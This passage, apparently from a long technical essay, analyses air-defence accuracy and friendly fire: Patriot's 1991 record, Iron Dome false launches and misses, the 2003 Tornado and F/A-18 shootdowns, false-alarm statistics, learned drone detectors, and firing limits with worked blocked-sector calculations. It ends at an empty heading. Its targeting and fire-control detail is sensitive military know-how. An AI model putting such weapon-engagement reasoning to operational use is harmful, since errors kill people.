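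These limits prevent an exact measurement of the miss distance, but a large miss is still recognisable because an uncertainty of one step is too small to explain a gap of nine steps. Sullivan and colleagues checked the method on this point and found it sound, though they did not remeasure the tapes.

Lewis and Postol also made a comparison that does not depend on fine measurement. The Army counted 18 failures in the whole war, while Lewis and Postol counted 26 to 28 on the tapes alone. Even if only engagements with a flash on the ground or extensive damage count as failures, 19 remain. The Army's figure could then be right only if the Army was right about Scuds knocked off course and Patriot succeeded in nearly every other engagement.

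A reply from critics, *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, objects that the criteria for success virtually guaranteed a finding of failure. The objection has some merit in close cases, because Lewis and Postol scored some engagements as failures when the warhead seemed to continue unchanged, even though they did not see it land. The objection is much weaker where a warhead exploded on the ground.

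The success rate was therefore probably low, but nobody can estimate it reliably. GAO found a handful of well-documented successes and the videos show none, but both findings can be correct because at least 15 engagements are missing from the tapes. Israeli evidence also suggests a low rate. Dan Shomron, Israel's wartime chief of staff, and Moshe Arens, a former defence minister, said in 1993 that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel.

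The videos reveal less about why the interceptors missed. A Patriot that failed to find its target self-destructed after a set delay, so an explosion 630 metres from the target does not necessarily mean the predicted intercept point was wrong by 630 metres. Lewis and Postol also suspected that the fuse reacted too late to such fast missiles.

### Deciding whether to fire at all

Some systems predict where a threat will land and ignore it if nobody is there. Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, does this with rockets. The principle follows from school physics. Without air resistance and over flat ground, a projectile launched at speed *v* and angle *θ* lands at a distance of:

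range = *v*² × sin(2*θ*) / *g*

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. A projectile launched at 300 metres per second and 45° has a range of about 9.2 km. If the measured speed is 1 per cent too high, the predicted landing point moves by about 180 metres, which can be enough to move it from a field to a street. Real calculations include air resistance and wind. They also need a current map, because the system would treat a new housing estate missing from the map as open ground.

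Ignoring harmless rockets saves many interceptors. In May 2023, according to Janes (2023), 1,139 rockets crossed into Israel and Iron Dome intercepted 437, which the military called a success rate of 95.6 per cent. That percentage implies that about 457 rockets counted as threats and about 680 did not. A rate calculated this way depends on the same predictions it is meant to assess. If the computer wrongly predicts that a rocket will land in a field, that rocket is left out of the calculation unless somebody adds it back afterwards.

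#### Launches at nothing

On the night of 25 March 2018, Iron Dome fired a salvo of interceptors after mistaking machine-gun fire from a Hamas exercise in Gaza for a rocket launch towards the Israeli community of Zikim. Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who headed Israel's air defences, said that the object had behaved like a ballistic missile in every way and that the crew had had five seconds to decide. *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction* (Ahronheim, 2018) reports that he blamed "over-sensitivity" and denied any human or technical error. The military had raised the system's sensitivity because of demonstrations planned in Gaza.

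If the settings were as ordered, Haimovich was right that nothing had broken. But bullets also follow a ballistic path, so treating every object on such a path as a rocket is a model error. Gunfire in Gaza had already set off an Iron Dome launch in November 2015, after upgrades made the system more sensitive, according to Ynetnews' *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015).

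Accounts put the cost of the interceptors at between half a million and a million dollars. Ahronheim gives 10 interceptors at about $50,000 each, and Guttman (2018), in *IDF official*, gives 10 at $100,000. Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, gives about 20 at $50,000. Sirens also sent thousands of people to shelters, and Gross points out that false alarms may make them slower to react next time. Israeli tanks also shelled two Hamas positions in response.

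The Iron Dome launches briefly looked successful because nothing had landed in Israel (The Jewish Chronicle's *Iron Dome detected machine gun fire across the border, officials say* (2018)). In 1991, the Army's scorers had likewise inferred success when they found no craters.

Needless launches continued in 2026, this time at Israel's own shells. On 28 July an interceptor flew towards Israeli artillery fire aimed at Lebanon, according to Israel National News' *Interceptor mistakenly launched in response to IDF artillery fire* (2026), which does not name the system. On 5 September Iron Dome mistakenly reacted to an Israeli shell fired at Gaza, according to the military (NEWSru.co.il's *«Железный купол» попытался перехватить снаряд* (2026)). Nobody was hurt in that incident. The military began reviewing both incidents, but its first statements gave no technical cause.

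#### Threats let through

People have died when defence systems missed threats. In May 2023 an interceptor missed a rocket that then hit a flat in Rehovot, killing one person and injuring five. Fabian (2023) reports in *IDF* that the military blamed a technical fault, and that a fault in a battery near Ashkelon in May 2021 may have contributed to the deaths of two women.

Another fault, earlier in May 2023, kept Iron Dome from stopping rockets that hit the Sderot area and wounded three foreign workers. The system intercepted six of ten rockets that did not fall in open areas. The air force found and repaired a technical problem, and the interception rate afterwards was 90.5 per cent (Ynetnews' *IDF probe finds, fixes Iron Dome glitch during Gaza barrage*). At that rate, the system would miss four or more rockets in ten in only about one in a hundred such barrages, so the misses were unlikely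 to be bad luck alone. The military did not say in any of these cases whether software or a wrong prediction was to blame.

The closest public case of a prediction problem involves Israel's defences against longer-range missiles. In June 2025 an Iranian missile split in flight, and the interceptors targeted only its rear section. The warhead, which the system had not detected correctly, hit a residential area of Haifa, and no siren sounded. Fabian (2025) reports three people lightly hurt, while Ynetnews' *IDF confirms Iranian warhead hit Haifa without siren after system glitch* reports eight wounded. Many people were already sheltering because of an earlier warning on their phones. The investigators called it a detection failure, but there was also a tracking problem, because one track had become several and only one of them mattered, as in 1991.

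In March 2026 two Hezbollah missiles got through to central Israel and wounded 16 people. The military called this an "isolated failure" and made adjustments after an investigation (Fabian, *IDF*, 2026). Later that month a malfunction in David's Sling, another Israeli system, let two Iranian missiles hit Dimona and Arad (AFP, *Israel's David's Sling system failed to intercept Iranian missiles*, 2026). The military did not publish the technical cause of either failure.

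### Controls on prediction

If the motion model fits, the gaps between prediction and measurement scatter evenly around zero. The association test checks each gap separately, so a program should also check whether the gaps keep falling on the same side of zero. With a typical gap of 100 metres, the average of ten should lie within about 62 metres of zero in 95 per cent of cases. If ten measurements in a row average 100 metres ahead of the prediction, the model is almost certainly wrong, and the program can increase its allowance for unmodelled movement and warn the crew. The program should also count missing echoes, because an echo that falls outside the range gate leaves no gap to measure, as happened with the Scud at Dhahran.

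A program can also run several motion models in parallel, for example one for steady flight, one for a turn and one for a missile slowed by the air. After each measurement, it gives more weight to the models that predicted well:

new weight = old weight × e^(−*d*²/2), rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1

In this formula, *d* is the gap divided by the typical gap, which is assumed to be the same for every model. If two models start with equal weights, the typical gap is 100 metres, and one model is wrong by 50 metres and the other by 250, their new weights are 95 and 5 per cent. The method switches quickly when a target starts to turn. But if one model predicts a left turn and another a right turn, their average is a straight course, which is unlikely under either model. The weights also always add up to 100 per cent, even when every model is bad, so the program must check whether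 the best one is good enough. A model learned from data needs the same check, because it may fail on movements unlike those in its training examples.

A track without new measurements needs a **time limit**, for the same reason that late data needs an age limit. If the two errors from the table act together, the position error after *t* seconds is 10*t* + 15*t*² metres, which reaches a permitted error of 200 metres after 3.3 seconds. After that, the system should keep showing the track, clearly marked as predicted, but should not fire on it.

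Recalculation shortens the prediction time. In the table, an acceleration that the model leaves out causes an error of 1,500 metres over ten seconds but only 60 over the last two. The computer should therefore update the intercept point until the interceptor can no longer change course far enough to use the correction. Before launch, waiting improves the prediction but uses up time, so the system should calculate the latest launch time that can still succeed. If the threat allows it, the crew can use the interval to look for a second source. After launch, the same updates can show that there is nothing to hit. In 2015 the interceptor exploded in mid-air once it became apparent that there was no target. Designers must also consider where the pieces will fall, since Lewis and Postol's videos include Patriots that dived into the ground and exploded.

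Engineers can use observed misses to improve the model if the misses were measured. If interceptors keep arriving behind their targets, the model or a time setting has a constant error, which engineers can remove. Reducing misses scattered on all sides requires better measurements or a shorter prediction time. The Army said in 2003 that it had added data recording to its weapons because of the 1991 experience. Officials also waited to analyse the data before concluding how many Iraqi missiles Patriot had hit in 2003, according to Government Executive's *Army claims perfect missile interception record in Iraq war* (2003).

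Sullivan and colleagues add that someone other than the programme office and the manufacturer should also judge a new weapon's results. The judges need to count needless launches too, because an engineer who sees only the rockets that got through will keep raising the sensitivity, and gunfire will set off the system again.

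## Recognising what the object is

A track can have the right time, position and course and still belong to something that nobody should shoot at. The system therefore has to decide what type of object it is tracking (classification) and which side it belongs to (identification). The two decisions often merge. If a battery classifies an object as an incoming ballistic missile, the crew will also treat it as hostile, because friendly forces have no reason to fire one at them.

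### What a wrong class changes

The computer uses the object's class to choose a motion model, so a wrong class leads to a wrong intercept point. Suppose it misclassifies an aircraft in level flight as a falling ballistic missile. The model then includes gravity but not wing lift, and after 10 seconds the predicted position is ½ × 9.81 × 10² = 490 metres too low.

A program that misclassifies an object in a camera image can also get its position wrong. A single camera measures direction but not distance, so the program may estimate distance from the object's apparent size and the real size of the type it assumes. A drone half a metre wide at 500 metres looks as wide as a three-metre drone at 3 km. If the program mistakes the large drone for the small one, it places the drone 2.5 km too close.

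The class also determines how long the crew thinks it can wait. A missile flying straight at a radar at 300 metres a second from 18 km away will arrive in one minute, but an aircraft on the same course will pass overhead. A crew that mistakes the aircraft for a missile will therefore think it has only a minute to act. If a crew instead mistakes a missile flying at 700 metres a second for an aircraft and spends 20 seconds trying to contact it, the missile gets 14 km closer.

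### Written rules and learned models

Designers can write classification rules based on speed, height and path. Take an invented rule for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on a radar's own signal. It might require four conditions:

- a speed above 200 metres a second
- a course that passes within 2 km of the radar
- a descent
- no reply to IFF

A fast jet with a broken transponder also meets all four conditions if it is descending to an airfield next to the radar. Raising the minimum speed to 400 metres a second would exclude most landing jets, but also slower missiles. The designer can see this trade-off, and testers can run recordings of friendly flights through the rule and count the matches before anyone relies on it.

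Engineers build a learned model by giving a program many labelled examples. The program adjusts millions of internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The model can pick up details that nobody knows how to write as a rule, such as the difference between a distant drone and a bird. But it has no written list of conditions for identifying an object, and nobody can work out those conditions from the numbers. Engineers know its error rate only for situations like those in their tests.

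Patriot's automatic rules are also "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations, according to Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years. A contractor's engineer told him that the rules came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where far more objects can be mistaken for a missile.

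### The British Tornado, March 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. Both crew members died. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. The Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them, and the aircraft did not answer IFF.

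The British inquiry's report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), lists eight contributory factors. The first is the rules for classifying anti-radiation missiles. Programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide, so the rules were very broad, and the descending Tornado matched them. The inquiry thought that the rules should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Narrower rules would probably have saved the Tornado, but they could have missed a missile that Iraq had acquired without anyone knowing.

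The rules also counted a missing IFF reply as a sign of a missile. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF, called Mode IV, before engine start and found it working. But there is no firm evidence that the aircraft replied to any IFF interrogation during the mission. The inquiry considered a power failure the most likely explanation, and found that some such failures might not show in the cockpit. Procedures existed for aircraft without working IFF, but the crew could not follow them without knowing that their IFF had failed.

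Coalition aircraft also used Mode I, an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the Mode I codes into the battery's equipment. The inquiry concluded that this made the accident more likely. How much more likely depends on what was wrong with the aircraft's IFF set, because a set with no power would not have replied in either mode.

The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. The crew could therefore reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry thought that with this picture they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

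Because the computer had misclassified the Tornado, the crew had about a minute to decide, which was too little time to see the error corrected. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's IFF failure and found that the Patriot crew had followed its rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed on both points but also counted those rules among the causes. Its account is more useful to a designer because some transponders will always fail, and a system that treats a missing reply as evidence of a missile may fire on an aircraft whenever one does.

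### The American F/A-18, April 2003

On 2 April 2003 a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was flying his F/A-18 back to its aircraft carrier from central Iraq. Public accounts disagree about what the Patriot system had detected.

In one account, the batteries mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports on Central Command's summary of its investigation. One battery reported a missile to the command centre, which labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The matching reports made everyone more confident in the identification, and the command centre ordered two launches.

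Hawley gives a different account. After the loss of the Tornado, batteries kept their launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing, but left the engagement computer in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The system then reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to radar interference. An officer at the command centre ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the computer was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Near the predicted intercept point, the interceptor switched on its seeker, searched for a missile and detected the F/A-18.

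A false track would explain how anyone could mistake a jet for a much faster missile, which Central Command's summary does not explain. But Hawley (2007) had earlier written, in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, that the system misclassified the F/A-18 itself. The false track is the more convincing explanation, but the public record does not establish which account is correct. In either case, the second battery's report was weaker evidence than it seemed, because two radars of the same type running the same software can make the same mistake.

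Interference had already affected Patriot in January 1991, when stray signals from surveillance aircraft, jamming equipment and airport radars created false targets, according to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. The Army solved this with software changes and makeshift shrouds on the backs of the radars. Tests before 2003 had also shown that Patriot could misclassify objects, as Hawley reported in 2007, but developers had not fully corrected the problem and crew training did not cover it.

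### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It judged missile defence a substantial success, because Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, and none caused damage. On the shootings of friendly aircraft, it wrote that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. It did identify three shortfalls:

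- Mode IV IFF performed very poorly, as it already had in many exercises.
- Patriot, Aegis and surveillance aircraft did not reliably share and match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, but in this war friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

The board recommended repairing IFF, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft and giving operators more control. More control helps only if operators have reason to doubt the label on the screen, and the Army had trained them to trust it.

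The board's figures also show why a small error rate can be unacceptable. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or one for every 20,500 flights. Yet these were two of the 11 engagements that Hawley counts, or 18 per cent.

Such mistakes have continued. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026). The article is mainly about the loss of three American F-15s over Kuwait on 1 March 2026, which many people first blamed on a Kuwaiti Patriot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that Kuwaiti fighters are suspected instead. A former pilot told the magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested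 a small heat-seeking missile fired from behind.

### Why rare threats produce mostly false alarms

Suppose a system tracks 1,000 objects, one of which is hostile. Its classifier recognises 99 per cent of hostile objects and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones.

- real alarms: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99
- false alarms: 999 × 0.01 = 9.99
- probability that an alarm is real: 0.99 / (0.99 + 9.99) = 9 per cent

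There are about ten false alarms for each correct one, even though both rates sound excellent. The number of false alarms depends mainly on the false-alarm rate, as the next table shows for the same 1,000 tracks and 99 per cent detection rate.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per real one | Probability that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 50 | 2 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 10 | 9 per cent |
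| 0.1 per cent | 1 | 50 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 0.1 | 91 per cent |

The top row is plausible. Engineers who set standards for mobile phone networks want future networks to also detect drones, and their targets allow 5 per cent missed detections and 5 per cent false alarms. *Vehicle and UAV Detection and Tracking with LTE Downlink Reference Signals* (2026) uses these targets to assess a different arrangement, in which a receiver picks up reflections of ordinary phone signals. In a computer simulation of a suburban site, this arrangement fell far short of both targets.

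The same classifier's alarms are much more reliable in a heavy attack. If 500 of the 1,000 tracks are hostile, it raises 495 real alarms and 5 false ones, so 99 per cent of its alarms are real. An error rate measured in one situation is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust an alarm in another.

The same reasoning applies to a missing IFF reply. Suppose that hostile objects never reply and that 5 per cent of friendly aircraft fail to reply. Silence then multiplies the odds that an object is hostile by 20. If friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by 4,000 to one, the odds are still 200 to one that a silent object is friendly.

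Repeated classification can add false alarms. If the computer classifies each track ten times, with an independent 1 per cent chance of error each time, 9.6 per cent of harmless tracks will set off at least one alarm. Requiring several alarms in a row removes most of these false alarms. This requirement would not have helped the Tornado, which matched the criteria for a missile for as long as it kept descending on that path.

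### How learned detectors fail

Much of the public research on learned models in air defence concerns small drones, and many of the studies use cameras. Most of them test a detector on stored images, so they are better evidence of how the detector fails than of how often it would fail in service.

#### Fog, snow and unfamiliar scenes

Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, added artificial fog to clear videos of drones. Because the fog was the only change, any loss of accuracy came from it. They compared a detector trained only on clear images with one trained on an equal mix of clear and foggy images. The score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more drones, raises fewer false alarms and places its boxes more accurately.

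| Fog level | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear and foggy images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| 1 (lightest) | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| 3 | 0.188 | 0.463 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| 10 (thickest) | 0.022 | 0.093 |

The detector trained on clear images found 92 per cent of the drones in clear weather but only 38 per cent at the third of the ten fog levels. Testing only in clear weather and thick fog would not have shown how early this drop occurs. Training with fog delayed the drop considerably, but lowered the score in clear weather by 9 per cent.

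The fog was only roughly realistic. It was thickest in the middle of the picture, where most of the drones were, and the detector lost accuracy more slowly when the fog was spread evenly. The fog levels don't correspond to measured visibility, so nobody can use them to decide when to switch off a real camera. The study scored each image separately, whereas a real system can keep a track going through a few missed images. If misses were independent, a detector that finds 38 per cent of drones would miss one ten times in a row in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. But fog tends to hide the same drone in image after image, so long runs of misses are probably more common than that.

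Differences between image collections can affect drone detection more than bad weather does. In *Beyond Clear Skies*, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) tested seven detectors on computer-generated images of the same city scenes in clear and bad weather. Snow increased the share of missed drones by 15.8 percentage points and fog by 12.7, while false alarms hardly changed. On real images, the detectors missed about 10 per cent of drones in a collection that had also supplied some of their training images, but 47 per cent in an unfamiliar collection with more distant drones and different seasons. In a third collection, the standard detectors missed at least 61 per cent.

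Adding bad-weather images to the training data had mixed results. Averaged over the seven detectors, misses on the familiar collection fell from 9.8 to 5.4 per cent, but the share of detections that were false rose from 2.6 to 4.6 per cent. On the unfamiliar collection, false detections fell but misses stayed at 47 per cent. Engineers should therefore measure both kinds of error after every retraining, using images from the place where they will use the system.

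The type of sensor also affects tracking. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) compared infrared and ordinary cameras on 121 recorded sequences. Infrared tracking scored 15 to 16 points higher on a scale where perfect tracking scores 100.

#### Confidence that does not match accuracy

A learned detector attaches a confidence to each detection, usually between 0 and 1. If the confidence is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of detections with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Engineers measure the mismatch by sorting detections into groups of similar confidence:

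calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of detections in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

If a detector gives every detection a confidence of 0.9 and only 70 per cent are correct, its calibration error is 0.2. In most arrangements tested in *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection*, the error was between 0.035 and 0.058, but in one it was 0.475. That arrangement had a new component for calculating confidence but kept the old threshold for accepting a detection. Its tracking with the ordinary camera scored only 0.02, compared with about 56 for the arrangements that combined the two cameras' detections. A threshold is therefore valid only for the version of the model that engineers set it for.

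A low average calibration error can also hide larger errors at some confidence levels. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) found that an infrared detector was overconfident when its confidence was around 0.55, while every method in the study was well calibrated near 1. This overconfidence would affect a system that alerts a person at 0.5, but not one that acts only on very high confidence.

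#### Position errors

The detectors misplace some of the objects they find. In the fog study, the boxes around the drones that the detector still found overlapped the correct boxes by about 75 per cent at every fog level. If two boxes of equal size differ only by a sideways shift, that overlap means a shift of one seventh of the drone's width, or a few centimetres for a small drone. Lenhard and colleagues found larger errors. In their snow scenes, the score fell further when they required accurate boxes, so snow made the detectors place boxes less accurately as well as miss more objects. Errors in a box's size are more serious than small shifts if a program uses the size to estimate distance. A box 10 per cent too narrow makes a drone 1 km away appear about 110 metres further off.

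*Fusion of Cellular ISAC and Passive RF Sensing for UAV Detection and Tracking* (2025) describes a field test in which a commercial radar and several radio receivers tracked a drone. The radar's position error sometimes exceeded 150 metres, especially when the drone turned sharply or slowed down. For comparison, the performance targets for drone detection by phone networks allow an error of 10 metres. The researchers suspected that the radar's errors arose because its tracking filter relied too heavily on its own predictions, but they could not confirm this because the manufacturer keeps the software secret.

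### Checks before acting on a class

#### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A program can compare each new input with the training examples and flag it if it is too different. *Cognitive Fusion of ZC Sequences and Time-Frequency Images for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) applies this method to drones' radio signals. If a program mistakenly flags 5 per cent of familiar inputs, and flagged objects must wait for a person to check them, about one familiar threat in 20 will have to wait.

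Measures of uncertainty have shown little benefit in camera studies. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* tested a measure of how little evidence the model had for its answer. This measure separated good detections from bad ones no better than ordinary confidence did, and using uncertainty to choose between sensors left the tracking score unchanged at 56.57. In *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation*, the combined uncertainty stayed between 0.009 and 0.046, which left little room to distinguish reliable answers from unreliable ones.

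For a known problem such as fog, measuring the condition directly seems safer than relying on the model's confidence score. With a visibility meter, the system can detect when visibility is poor and stop treating a camera image without drones as evidence that none are there. It should still use any drone detections the camera does make.

#### Setting the threshold for the real sky

Training collections usually contain far more threats than the real sky does, so engineers have to correct the confidence for the difference:

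odds in the field = odds from the model × (odds of a threat in the field / odds of a threat in the training data)

Suppose that half the training examples were threats and the model gives a well-calibrated confidence of 90 per cent that a track is a threat, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one track in 1,000 is a threat in the field, the odds become 9 × 1/999, and the probability falls to 0.9 per cent. This correction assumes that threats and harmless objects look the same in the field as they did in training, but the results on unfamiliar collections make that doubtful.

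Lenhard and colleagues show that reducing missed detections can increase false alarms. When they had a detector examine each picture in small sections, the share of the smallest drones it missed fell from 74 to 43 per cent. But the share of all detections that were false rose from 24 to 43 per cent, and the time taken per picture rose from 12 milliseconds to more than 50.

#### Asking a second, independent sensor

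In the example of 1,000 tracks, suppose that a second sensor has the same error rates and that the system raises an alarm only if both sensors agree. If their errors are independent, false alarms fall from 9.99 to about 0.1 (999 × 0.01 × 0.01), and the probability that an alarm is real rises from 9 to 91 per cent. But the share of threats missed also rises, from 1 to about 2 per cent.

Most of the benefit of a second sensor disappears if it shares a weakness with the first. If shared interference or software makes the second sensor repeat just one in ten of the first one's false alarms, about 1.1 false alarms remain and fewer than half of all alarms are real. This is why agreement between two Patriot batteries was poor evidence in 2003.

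The field test with radar and radio receivers supports combining different kinds of sensor. The receivers, which stood around the field while the radar stood in one corner, produced a position in 206 of 216 attempts. After the researchers filtered out implausible positions, the receivers complemented the radar well. But a receiver can detect only a drone that transmits, so a rule requiring both sensors to agree would ignore every silent drone.

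How the program treats a sensor that detects nothing also matters. The program in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* recorded this as "don't know" instead of "no drone". Because most of the images contained a drone, this made the combined system less likely to report that there was none. The paper justifies this as the safe choice when information is missing, which is true for a system that only alerts a guard but not for one that fires at whatever it detects.

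Opponents may also try to make one object look like another. Error rates measured on ordinary traffic do not apply in that case, because the opponent is choosing the inputs on which the classifier does worst. Sensors that measure different physical properties are harder to deceive at the same time, and a classification based on a single property is less trustworthy when deception is likely.

#### Letting a simple rule overrule the model

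A monitoring program can check the learned model's label against facts that hold for every object of that class. If the model labels an object as a ballistic missile, the monitor can check that its speed is plausible for one, that its path traces back to a possible launch site and that it has not flown level. If a check fails, the monitor removes the label and blocks automatic firing. The monitor should be short enough for people to read in full, and should use measurements that the model does not control.

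The argument for such monitors comes mainly from accidents. The Tornado was following the published speed and height procedures for a return to its base, and a monitor programmed with these procedures could have withheld the missile label. In Central Command's account of the F/A-18, operators mistook a jet for a much faster missile, an error that a simple speed check should catch. If there was in fact a false track, it might have passed the check, because interference can produce a track with a missile's speed.

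A monitor can also reject a real missile if its limits are wrong. In 1991, Iraq's Scuds slowed sharply as they fell, and the Defense Science Board describes the missiles Iraq fired in 2003 as relatively slow. A minimum speed based on how fast the Scuds flew at high altitude would have excluded the Scuds as they fell and some of the 2003 missiles. The limits therefore have to cover every expected missile type throughout its flight. The monitor should also report each label it removes so that a person can restore it.

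#### Refusing to classify

If no class is clearly best, a classifier can label the object "unknown" and keep collecting measurements instead of choosing the most likely class. This would probably have been enough for the Tornado, since a change in its path would have ruled out a missile.

Suppose, in the example of 1,000 tracks, refusal removes eight of the ten false alarms but also withholds a label from 5 per cent of the real threats that the classifier would have recognised. The probability that an alarm is real then rises from 9 to about 32 per cent, and the system recognises 94 per cent of threats instead of 99. Some of the threats left unlabelled will get a label later, if there is time.

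Leaving objects unclassified also creates work for people. If the computer leaves 3 per cent of 1,000 tracks unclassified and a person needs 20 seconds for each, the 30 unknown objects take ten minutes, which is longer than the flight of an Al Hussein missile. The system should therefore list first the unknown objects that could do harm soonest. Designers also have to decide in advance what the system does with objects that are still unknown when time runs out, because firing at all of them only delays the wrong shots, and never firing at them will let through a missile of an unfamiliar type.

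## Limiting where, when and for how long the system may fire

Checks on clocks, alignment, tracks and labels make a wrong decision less likely, and firing limits reduce the harm when the system or its crew makes one anyway. The simplest limit is a metal stop that keeps a gun from turning towards its own ship's bridge. It doesn't depend on the clock, the track or the operator's judgement, so it works even when all three are wrong.

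A limit on firing can't be trusted if it relies on a faulty measurement. If the Iranian unit that shot down Flight PS752 had stored a no-fire corridor for departing airliners, its 105° error in north would have made the airliner appear far outside the corridor, and the computer would have allowed the shot. An interlock that blocked firing until the coordination centre replied would still have worked, because it doesn't use north. Iran instead relied on a written procedure that required the operator to wait for a reply, and the equipment let the operator fire without one.

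| Limit | Error it can contain | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked sector | A false track or wrong identity in the direction of a protected place | A wrong north turns the sector too, or the protected object moves |
| Protected air corridor | A friendly aircraft's failure to answer IFF | The aircraft leaves the corridor, or an attacker uses it |
| Range and height limits | A wrong label on an object outside the threat's likely path | The radar is tilted, or rounds that miss fly on past the limit |
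| Time window | A system left in automatic mode | The clock is wrong |
| Expiry of permission | An old approval applied to a new situation | The program renews the approval by itself |
| Ammunition limit | Repeated firing at nothing | The first burst does the harm |
| Mechanical stop | Any software or data error that turns a gun the wrong way | The metal breaks, or the crew moves the mount |
| Abort | A mistake that someone notices after launch | The radio link fails, or the order comes too late |
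| Self-destruction | An interceptor that misses | The charge fails, or debris lands on people |

### Corridors and height limits

After the 2003 losses, the Defense Science Board recommended return corridors, which protect an aircraft based on its position and so still work when its transponder is dead. A corridor needs a margin for radar errors. At 50 km, an alignment error of half a degree moves every track about 440 metres sideways, so the protected area has to extend at least that far beyond the corridor itself on each side. An attacker who discovers the corridor may fly a missile along it. To counter this, commanders can move the corridor regularly, and the program can withdraw protection from anything faster than the aircraft that use it.

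Height limits guard against a different mistake, misreading an aircraft's altitude. On USS Vincennes, an interlock that blocked shots at unconfirmed aircraft above 10,000 feet would have relied on the computer's correct height for the airliner rather than the crew's mistaken reports that it was descending. It would also have blocked shots at a real attacker at that height, so such a limit suits a ship that expects only low-flying missiles.

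Limits on the target's position do not limit where the ammunition goes. If a gun may engage only targets within 2 km, shells that miss still travel several kilometres further. To protect people beyond the target, the limit has to apply to where the barrel points.

### How wide a blocked sector has to be

A village 200 metres wide and 3 km from a gun extends 1.9° to either side of its centre, as seen from the gun. The sector where the gun is blocked from firing has to be wider than that, because the gun may be slightly misaligned, the barrel keeps turning for a moment after the computer orders a stop, and the rounds scatter.

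margin = alignment error + turning rate × firing delay + spread of rounds

The gun is following a target that crosses in front of it at 250 metres a second, 1 km away. The barrel therefore turns by 0.25 radians, or 14.3°, a second. If the last round leaves 0.2 seconds after the order to stop, the calculation is:

- alignment error: 0.5°
- barrel movement during the delay: 14.3 × 0.2 = 2.9°
- spread of rounds, at four times a typical scatter of 0.1°: 0.4°
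- margin on each side: 3.8°
- whole blocked sector: 2 × (1.9 + 3.8) = 11.4°

At the village's distance, the margin is about 200 metres on each side. It has to allow for all the errors pointing towards the village at once, which can happen because a misalignment stays the same from shot to shot and the barrel always runs on in the direction it is already turning. Engineers often combine random errors by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root, but here that would give only 3.0°, which is too little.

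A closer target can require a wider margin. If the target crosses at 500 metres instead of 1 km, the barrel turns twice as fast and moves 5.7° during the delay. The margin must then be 6.6°, and with the sector above, the last rounds could pass over the middle of the village. The computer should therefore recalculate the margin from the current turning rate. A fixed sector has to allow for the fastest turn the gun can make, and at 100° a second, the delay alone would require 20° on each side.

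The computer must also check the direction of the barrel, because a gun aims ahead of a moving target. If shells average 1,000 metres a second, the barrel in this example points about 14° ahead of the target. A program that checked only the target's direction would let the gun fire into the village while the target was still about 14° away from it.

The sector settings can also be wrong. If the computer stores the sector as compass directions, an error in north rotates the sector along with every other compass direction the system uses. If it stores the sector relative to the gun's base, an error in north does not move the sector, but the crew must reset it whenever they move the gun. Using both methods, and blocking a shot if either forbids it, protects against each method's weakness but enlarges the area the gun cannot fire into.

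### Three accidents with guns

#### USS Jarrett and USS Missouri, 1991

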